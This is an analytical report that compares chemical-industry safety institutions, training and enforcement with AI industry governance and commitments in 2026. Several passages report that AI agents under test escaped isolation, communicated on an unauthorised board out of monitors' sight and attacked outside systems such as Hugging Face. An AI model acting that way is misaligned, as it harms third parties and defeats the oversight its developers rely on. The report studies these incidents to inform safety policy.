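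The CSB had asked only for teaching on reactive hazards. AIChE proposed a broader clause covering all process hazards, and ABET approved it in October 2011 (CSB, 2012). Accreditors began applying it in the 2012–2013 evaluations, according to *Process Safety in the Classroom*. A department must now teach students to design, analyse and control processes "including the hazards associated with these processes". ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria*, open for comment in December 2025, keep that wording.

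The clause doesn't specify how much to teach, and it doesn't require a separate course. It also would not have covered one of T2's two owners, the chemist who developed the recipe, because it applies to chemical engineering programmes. AIChE's *Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE) Certificate Program* recommends the SAChE courses to chemistry students too, but chemistry departments don't have to follow that advice.

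### What students learned afterwards

More departments now require a course in process safety. Ford and colleagues surveyed universities in the United States and Canada in 2023 and compared the answers with those from three earlier surveys.

| Year | Departments that replied | Share with a required process safety course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
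| 2023 | 95 | about 44% |

The CSB gives a lower figure for 2006, 11% of 180 departments. Both figures amount to about 20 departments, so the CSB probably included departments that never replied in its total. If departments that teach process safety are more likely to answer a survey about it, the later percentages are too high as well.

The largest increase in the table came just after the new clause took effect, which suggests that the clause helped. It was not the only influence, because the share was already rising and companies were soon paying for better teaching material. Another 46% of departments in 2023 had no required course but covered process safety within other courses. That satisfies the clause, but Ford and colleagues found that these departments expected less of their students than departments with a required course.

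Across all departments, students were expected to know least about codes and standards, so many graduates may first encounter them at work. OSHA relies on these documents when it cites a company for departing from good practice. Instructors said that their timetables were full and that many instructors had no industrial experience. One wrote that students could not think of a single way for liquid to flow backwards through a pipe. In departments with a required course, the most widely used materials were videos from accident investigators at the CSB, which 89% showed, while 63% used SAChE courses.

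None of these surveys tested what graduates know. The closest evidence is a 2021 poll of readers of AIChE's magazine, in which 77% said that their degree had not taught them enough about process safety. AIChE reported that 40% had received no such teaching. But the poll did not separate recent graduates from people who studied decades earlier, so it can't show whether the 2011 change worked. *Analysis of chemical engineering curriculum to improve process safety competency*, a study of 300 leading universities worldwide, found that undergraduate degrees still gave the subject too little attention.

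### Courses and a certificate for working engineers

CCPS offers a one-day workshop for senior executives, and courses for people already in industry on subjects such as investigating accidents and recognising the warning signs of a disaster. It is also developing training for engineers in their first years of work. The first two modules cover how to manage changes to a plant and how to read the diagrams of its pipes and instruments.

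Experienced engineers can apply for CCPS's professional certificate. AIChE requires five years' experience from applicants with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and ten from everyone else. Applicants also need three references and must pass a four-hour exam with 120 multiple-choice questions and six essays. The application and exam together cost $400. Certificate holders must complete 48 hours of further training every three years and follow AIChE's code of ethics. Members of the committee that created the certificate also had to sit the exam.

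The CCPS certification exam gives engineers a reason to learn what is in CCPS's books. *CCPS Certification Process for Certified Process Safety Professional* describes a body of knowledge that CCPS had largely defined, with its guidelines on risk-based process safety at the core. But the certificate is voluntary, and nearly 600 people hold it, about two for each CCPS member organisation. Candidates take the exam online and may consult books and the internet, but they must write their own answers. That rule has become harder to enforce now that chatbots can draft essays.

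### What exists for AI

AI has parts of this system, but they are not connected. ABET accredits computer science degrees, and its computing criteria already require some teaching on security, so a clause on AI hazards would fit easily beside it. But the clause would miss many of the people who develop AI, because accreditation is voluntary, several leading computer science departments do without it, and AI developers also hire mathematicians and physicists.

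Computing also has professional societies, including the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society, which help write a recommended computer science curriculum. The Forum belongs to neither and has no role like AIChE's in setting degree requirements. If it wanted universities to teach its testing methods, it would have to persuade them one by one or work through a society it does not control.

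Several universities teach AI safety. Stanford has offered an introductory course, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also worked at OpenAI, taught one at Harvard in autumn 2025. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has written a textbook, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact runs online courses. No rule requires these courses to cover the same topics. The MATS programme pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship. Such programmes mainly train safety researchers, whereas SAChE is for every student who might one day run a plant.

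The Forum's main contribution is money for research. Its AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in a first round and $5.2 million to 11 recipients in a second round in November 2025, an average of about $400,000 each. The Fund chose the second-round recipients from over 100 proposals, and four were universities, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. For example, the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users. An earlier grant helped pay for a 322-question test on practical virology problems, which developers can use to check whether a model would help someone do dangerous work.

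These grants may train some students along the way, but none of the 11 projects is a course or a textbook. The fund also has little left, since the two rounds used more than $9 million of the Frontier Model Forum's $12 million pool and the rest is reserved for narrow research projects (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute awarded £27 million to 60 projects, with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). That is nearly four times what the Forum's fund has awarded, but it is also for research.

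### Could training spread safe practice in AI?

A good safety method taught at one frontier AI developer could reach the others within a few years without an accreditor's help, mainly because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. American universities awarded nearly 8,700 bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering in 2022, and those graduates went to work at thousands of plants. Far fewer people decide how a frontier model is tested and released. They also take their habits with them when they change employers, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic.

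However, training would probably do less good at those companies than it might have done at T2. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many safety specialists, and their agents still broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Their staff surely knew that an agent might get out of a badly sealed test environment. They needed someone to check that the environment was sealed, which depends more on procedure than on education. T2's closer counterpart is a small firm that builds a product on another company's model, gives it access to customers' systems and does not know how this can go wrong. There are many such firms, and the small group of frontier researchers who move between jobs will not bring safety knowledge to them.

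The lack of a licence is a weaker objection than it seems. The council that writes American engineering licence exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. But many chemical engineers in American industry have no licence either, because state laws often exempt manufacturers' employees. In chemical engineering, the degree did most of what people might expect a licence to do.

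The lack of a settled syllabus is a harder problem. A student who learned in 1990 why a large reactor needs more cooling than a small one can still use that knowledge. Much of a course on how attackers defeat a model's safeguards could be out of date before its students graduate. Lessons about method last longer, and T2 illustrates several. Engineers should test a system beyond the conditions they expect, not assume that a large version will behave like a small one, and stop to investigate when something surprising happens. A course could teach these lessons through real cases, as chemical engineering departments do with the CSB's videos. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face would make a good first case.

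AI systems also do a growing share of building AI, and university courses will not reach them. A developer can give the same written procedure to every copy of a model at once, which makes instruction easier in one respect, but the developer still has to check that the model follows it. As AI systems take over this work, fewer people supervise more of it, and they need to understand the hazards at least as well as the people who used to do the work themselves. T2's employees relied on one engineer to bring any runaway reaction under control, but when one occurred, he did not understand what was happening either.

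The Forum's six member companies could train engineers directly because they hire a large share of the people who work on frontier models, whereas CCPS had to work through universities because graduates went to so many employers. Starting with their next group of recruits, the companies could require every new employee to pass a common course before running a dangerous test or giving an agent access to the internet. They could also offer the course free to the firms that build on their models. This would be faster than changing degree requirements. ABET took two years to act on the CSB's recommendation, and the first students to spend a whole degree under the new rule graduated several years after that.

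## Whether peer pressure changes what member companies do

When one chemical company has a serious accident, the public often blames the whole industry, so each company has a reason to press the others to be careful. Responsible Care, the American trade association's code of conduct, was meant to organise that pressure. Economists who studied its early years found that members did not cut pollution faster than other companies but had fewer serious accidents. In AI, Anthropic and OpenAI made safety promises in quick succession in the autumn of 2026, while Meta's chief executive saw no need for the industry to slow down.

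### How one company's accident costs the others

The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) links the fall to a few well-publicised accidents, above all Bhopal. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished its owner from chemical companies in general. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that Dow Canada had seen a similar pattern in the early 1980s, when people within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow. Among people who lived farther away, a company with a clean record could do little by itself to improve its reputation.

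King and Lenox describe this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishing ground that any boat can help to ruin, an idea King later developed with Michael Barnett. Unlike overfishing, which hurts fishermen directly, pollution hurts a chemical company only if people notice and object. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can therefore protect its members by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

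Peer pressure also depends on the number of companies. Suppose an accident at one company would cost its industry $600 million in lost business. Split equally among six companies, the loss would be $100 million each, which gives every company good reason to press a careless competitor. With 160 equal companies, each would lose less than $4 million and could hope that others would do the pressing. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in 1965. He added that a few members sometimes have so much at stake that they will pay more than their share, and King and Lenox give the chemical company DuPont as an example.

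An association without penalties can still apply pressure in its meetings. The head of a lagging company may be embarrassed when competitors see its record, even in private. Managers may also come to share the values in a code, or copy a competitor's method because it saves money.

A company can join for the reputation and change nothing. King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies look alike once they all belong to the same programme. After an accident, a careless member can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds the problem of free riding, in which a company leaves the work to others and still benefits from the industry's better reputation. Jennifer Nash notes that firms can get many of the benefits of an association's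 lobbying without joining, so a demanding code may drive members away. She finds that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes, one of which covered process safety, contained more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each chose its own target. Each member's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes.

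A former president of the association had invited the public to "track us". In 1998 campaigners called 187 plants belonging to members to ask seven basic questions. At 72 of them, the callers could not reach anyone to answer, according to PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998).

King and Lenox had better data, because American plants that handle large amounts of certain toxic chemicals must report their emissions to the EPA every year, whether or not their owners belong to an association. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry.

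Large, well-known and relatively dirty companies were more likely to belong. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap was 0.045 a year, which is small compared with the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. But that comparison relied on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160.

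King and Lenox also looked at whether companies cut their total emissions faster after the programme began. The table combines their estimates to show the change in the yearly rate of reduction, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Each company with itself over time | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Between plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Each plant with itself over time | +19.3 | +10.7 |

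King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than they had before, while the rest of the industry improved faster. The first two rows support that conclusion, but in the last two, members also sped up, though by less than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, by drawing attention to them. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more accurately in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. Neither explanation attributes much improvement to peer pressure among members.

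The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. If heavily polluting companies are more likely to join, a simple comparison of members and non-members may make the programme look worse than it is. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), tried to address this by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and its results were no better for Responsible Care. In an early version of the analysis, several calculations showed that members' plants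 raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity by 7–9% relative to non-members' plants. Across all plants, this intensity was falling by an average of 6% a year.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists reached a more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that companies had to report to OSHA because they killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They found fewer of these accidents at plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care.

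The most likely reason for the difference is that accidents cost a company far more than its pollution does. An explosion can destroy a plant, stop production for months and bring lawsuits, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. By contrast, neighbours bear much of the harm from legal emissions. A manager who learns at an association meeting how to prevent explosions therefore has a strong reason to use the method even without pressure from competitors. If this explanation is right, members may have had fewer accidents because they learned from one another, with peer pressure playing only a small part.

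Accidents are also harder to hide than excess pollution. Inspectors and reporters come to a plant after a death, but King and Lenox needed several databases and a set of toxicity weights to work out which companies were polluting more than they should.

The result is also uncertain because serious accidents are rare, so a few of them can change it. OSHA's process safety standard, which took effect in 1992, partway through the programme's first decade, may have affected it too. The standard applied to members and non-members alike, but members were generally larger and may have complied sooner.

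### From a code of conduct to a body that writes guidance

The pollution studies cover Responsible Care before its main reforms. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) consider reliance on older data the main weakness of the debate about such programmes. The early results come from a period when members assessed themselves, so they do not show whether outside certification made a difference.

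The accident result is more relevant to CCPS because it concerns process safety. If members had fewer accidents because they learned from one another, a body that writes guidance could achieve some of the same effect without a code. CCPS may have contributed to the result, since many large companies took part in both programmes. Comparing Responsible Care members with non-members cannot separate the effects of the two programmes.

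CCPS can put less pressure on its members, because it does not ask chief executives to sign a yearly self-assessment. But companies are also less able to use CCPS membership to hide poor safety practices, because joining involves no public claim to have met a standard. The Forum is somewhere in between, because meeting its admission conditions suggests that a company was careful when it joined.

### Why AI developers might press one another

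AI developers meet several of the conditions for peer pressure. Each of the Forum's six members would bear a substantial share of any damage to the industry's reputation. Safety researchers move between these companies and know a lot about how competitors work. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 also gave the companies an obvious shared problem.

Rivalry, however, can weaken a company's commercial reason to prevent a competitor's accident. In the earlier example, each of six companies lost $100 million when one of them had an accident. Suppose customers also leave the careless company, and each competitor gains $120 million of their business. Each competitor would then be $20 million better off and have no commercial reason to have prevented the accident. This is a real possibility in AI, where customers can often switch to another company's model with little work.

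Investors do not seem to have punished the industry for the attacks either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. It had disclosed its own breaches less than four months earlier.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. He acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic and committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists with continuing access like that of employees. They would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

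Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost at once that developers should pace their progress. He also promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Of everything that happened in 2026, this looks most like peer pressure. A competitor had made a specific public promise, and silence would have been awkward for the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had other reasons to accept outside scrutiny after that attack, and the promise required little of the company on the day Altman made it.

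Amodei's own commitment is harder to attribute to peer pressure. He attributed it to the attack and to AI's growing role in building its successors, not to a competitor's promise. Staff may have had more influence. Their concerns became public through an employees' letter in July, and in September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

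In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry, so developers now had some encouragement from government as well. The statement about evaluators is Anthropic's own account of its conduct, and it would be more convincing if the evaluators described what they had been able to see and what Anthropic had withheld. Altman's promise also needs evaluators to confirm that OpenAI has given them the same kind of access.

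In the same essay, Amodei described how recruits can put pressure on other companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of specialists. But Amodei did not name any practice that had spread this way or any company that had adopted one, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic improves the rest of the industry.

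The blogger thezvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever they think will make them fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. He also objected that Anthropic's strategy encourages competitors to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. This does more harm than good if, as he believes, even the best current safety practice is inadequate.

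### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities. A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The timing shows how closely the two companies follow each other, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have worked out a new policy in a few hours.

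Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. But smaller research projects continued during the delay, UA.News reported, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Earlier that month, almost two months after Amodei first appealed for a slowdown, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year.

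Investors may have made the delay easier. The journalist Reed Albergotti of Semafor argued that a slower pace suits AI developers, because each more capable model costs far more than the last and investors want a route to profit. If he is right, some of what looks like caution also saves money. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors approved, because a broker recommended the shares and they entered a major index the same day.

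OpenAI's statement also suggests why peer pressure has been weak. The company said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It added that pausing work on its most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost". By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had belonged to the Forum for more than three years. OpenAI has an interest in making its pause look generous, but if it really could not tell how careful its competitors were, the Forum had not given members the information they would need to press a less careful member.

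OpenAI promised to regularly publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. The Forum could set a common method, as API and CCPS did for counting accidents. That would help members see how powerful one another's models were becoming, but not whether the safeguards were keeping up.

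### The companies that did not join in

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, a company can hold back a model without waiting for its competitors to agree. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, sounded closer to Altman when he said that people must never accept handing society over to AI. Meta's leaders shared much of the concern behind the proposed slowdown but did not support the slowdown itself.

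On 29 November, the day before the two statements, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had linked Gemini's recent progress and faster releases partly to AI's role in developing AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed the report in *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Nvidia is not a member of the Forum and sells the chips developers use to train their models.

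Peer pressure in 2026 therefore worked mainly between Anthropic and OpenAI, if it worked at all. Neither company wanted to rely on it. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI wrote that shared standards are essential to keep cautious developers from falling behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further, saying that self-regulation was not enough because a single company refusing to comply could endanger the public.

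The Forum could still strengthen the pressure by publishing what each member does. It could start with whether outside evaluators have access to the company, since when, and whether they can examine training as well as finished models. The answers would reveal no trade secrets, and they would help with the problem King and Lenox found in Responsible Care, where outsiders struggled to tell careful members from careless ones. Customers, journalists, and researchers choosing between job offers could see which companies had kept their promises.

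## What happens when nobody enforces the guidance

BP knew the published advice on where to put occupied buildings at a refinery, but it let contractors work in trailers beside a hazardous unit in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 of them in 2005. It needed someone to make it follow the advice. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser supplier in the town of West, Texas, also killed 15 people. That company had little to do with the large firms that write safety guidance, and it needed someone to bring it the advice. AI has both problems, and most of the remedies that companies and governments proposed in 2026 deal with companies that don't follow guidance they already have.

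### Trailers beside a refinery unit

According to the CSB's final report of March 2007, the Texas City explosion began when operators restarting a unit put far too much liquid into a tall distillation tower, partly because a faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a chimney open to the air, spilled out, and formed a flammable cloud, which exploded. Everyone who died was in or near the contractors' trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum. The contractors were working on a different unit, and nobody had warned them about the restart.

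API had published guidance on siting buildings in 1995, and CCPS followed with a book in 1996. API asked companies to assess the danger to people in buildings near process units, but it let each company choose its own criteria and set no minimum distance for trailers. The refinery's own procedure required staff to analyse a trailer's location before anyone used it. The team responsible for the largest trailer never finished the analysis, and contractors moved in anyway.

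An inspector would have struggled to prove from the API document alone that 121 feet was too close, but could quickly have shown from BP's procedure that a required analysis was missing. Texas City was therefore a failure of enforcement, but also of guidance, because the API document left the hardest decision to the company. API issued separate advice on trailers in 2007, after the CSB asked for it.

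The open chimney had a similar history. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, over a similar drum and wanted the company to connect it to a flare, which burns escaping vapour. API's guidance allowed such drums at the time, and OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco's own safety standard favoured flares, but in 1997 the company replaced one drum with another of the same kind, which later overflowed.

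At the CSB's urging, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for evidence of process safety. It also found that BP's management system did not ensure that refineries promptly adopted good engineering practices from outside the company. BP's auditors had concentrated on whether the required systems existed and paid too little attention to whether they worked.

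OSHA's process safety standard had been in force for almost 13 years when the tower overflowed, so the law already required good engineering practice. But OSHA had not yet started inspecting refineries systematically, and BP had little reason to expect a thorough inspection. After the explosion, OSHA fined the company about $21 million. In 2009 it proposed another $87 million in fines, mostly because BP had not made repairs it had promised.

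### A wooden fertiliser store

West Fertilizer kept ammonium nitrate, which can explode in a fire, in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers. On 17 April 2013 the building caught fire, and about 20 minutes later the fertiliser exploded. According to the CSB's 2016 final report, 12 emergency responders and three members of the public died, and more than 260 people were injured. Federal investigators later called the fire deliberate, a finding that others dispute. The CSB was more concerned with why a fire could lead to an explosion.

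Advice on storing ammonium nitrate had existed for decades, and EPA had published an alert about explosions in 1997, but little of it had reached the people in West. The firefighters had almost no training on the material. OSHA's process safety standard did not cover ammonium nitrate. An older OSHA rule set conditions for storing it, but many fertiliser dealers did not realise that the rule applied to them.

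One organisation, the company's insurer, had noticed problems at the site and made safety recommendations. In 2010 it declined to renew the policy because the company had not acted on them. Another insurer then took the company on. An insurer can enforce good practice only if the customer can't easily switch to a less demanding insurer.

After the explosion, two fertiliser trade associations set up ResponsibleAg, a programme that audits dealers against federal rules. The programme takes the guidance to small firms instead of waiting for them to look for it, but it is voluntary, so the least careful dealers can choose not to join.

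### Forum members that know the guidance

The Forum published a brief on the security of AI agents in June 2026. A month later, OpenAI's isolation and monitoring of its agents both failed in the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and OpenAI traced the attack to them only after Hugging Face had announced it.

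Isolation and monitoring are basic precautions for testing an agent that can attack computers, and OpenAI did not need a Forum brief to learn about them. A few weeks is also too short to judge whether the company had rejected the Forum's advice or had not yet applied it. As at Texas City, it is more useful to ask who could have checked the precautions. Before the test, an inspector might have asked for proof that the agents could not reach the internet. The Forum has no inspectors, and its published terms do not require members to show that they follow its briefs.

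Members can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic's safety framework used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

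A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the rivals may reach dangerous capabilities first, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the industry handles them. But a pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and the new policy removes the pledge in those circumstances. Anthropic did postpone a training run in November, so it can still hold back when it chooses, but it no longer promises to.

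The change broke no rule of the Forum, whose admission criteria require only a review process that could delay a model. California's SB 53 would not have prevented it either. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Developers and users outside the Forum

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is outside the Forum, as are France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi. Many of these developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Developers outside the Forum can read its reports, but they have made no commitment to one another or to its members.

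Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, which supports open-source software, that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months in September 2026. If that is right, and Forum members put strong safeguards on a dangerous ability, an open-weight model with the same ability and no such safeguards could be available to download about four months later.

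Some outsiders do accept common commitments. In November, ten AI companies, including Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris with six governments. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the declaration.

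The closest counterparts to West Fertilizer and T2 Laboratories are the many small firms that build products on another company's AI model. Most will never read a Forum report, so they will probably learn safe practices mainly from the company that supplies the model.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Several writers on AI have looked to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American industry body with more influence over its members than CCPS has. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends the nuclear industry's approach to AI developers. Operators founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, although the accident involved only one company.

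Every company that runs a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other operators spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team watches people at work, checks records and interviews staff. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies respond to a grade that carries no fine. At a closed annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives each company's grades. An executive whose plant was graded poorly had to face the people whose businesses it endangered. CCPS committee members also meet their competitors, but they are mostly engineers and do not see one another's inspection results.

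Besides embarrassing an operator, a poor INPO grade can raise its insurance premium. American operators insure their plants through a mutual company that they own, and that company requires INPO membership. An operator with poor grades can't switch to a less demanding insurer, as West Fertilizer did.

INPO's history suggests that it needs the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut a plant down. For several years INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board of directors, blaming senior managers, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees treats the case as evidence that peer pressure works best when a regulator is ready to act.

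During INPO's first two decades, annual unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators had their own reasons to avoid costly shutdowns.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few and share a reputation. But American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies that lost nothing by helping one another, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Google would see a rival's unreleased models. To limit this problem, the inspecting body's own staff could do more of the work, and the grade could cover how a company runs its tests without describing what its models can do.

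A presidential commission faced a similar problem when it considered how to adapt INPO to offshore drilling after BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon accident. Oil companies compete with one another too. In 2011 the commission recommended a separate safety institute and advised against housing it in API, because API was the industry's main lobbyist. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside API anyway. If the Forum became an inspecting body, its members would have to decide whether a board made up mainly of their policy staff should run it.

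### How American brokers police one another

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, or industry-run regulator, for American brokerage firms, which buy and sell securities for the public. Federal law requires almost all of these firms to join. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers must treat customers, examines firms' records, and fines, suspends or expels firms that break the rules. Expulsion is a severe penalty because the firm can no longer legally deal with the public.

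The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit new rules to the SEC, and most need its approval. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably does not let a private body put a company out of business without government review.

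FINRA's history shows why the supervision is necessary. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which had not stopped them. In 1996 the SEC censured the association and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. Membership was compulsory and the association could fine its members, but it had been unwilling to use its powers against the most important ones.

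Industry funds FINRA and INPO, as it does CCPS and the Forum, so industry funding does not by itself make a body powerless. FINRA and INPO can influence reluctant members because members have to let inspectors in, lose something if they perform badly, and cannot avoid the consequences by leaving.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, modelled on FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, since the tests would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

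Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

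李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the plan gives SAFA four main tasks: supporting outside testing before a model's release, writing rules for how developers report incidents, defining what companies must do to keep their voluntary safety promises, and accrediting independent auditors. Defining what those promises require could have made Anthropic's February policy change harder, but only if SAFA also had some say over when a company may withdraw a promise.

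The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to the tests the Commerce Department's centre runs, which they considered too limited. SAFA would decide which models need assessment. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or most open-source developers, although SAFA might cover their models later if they became capable enough.

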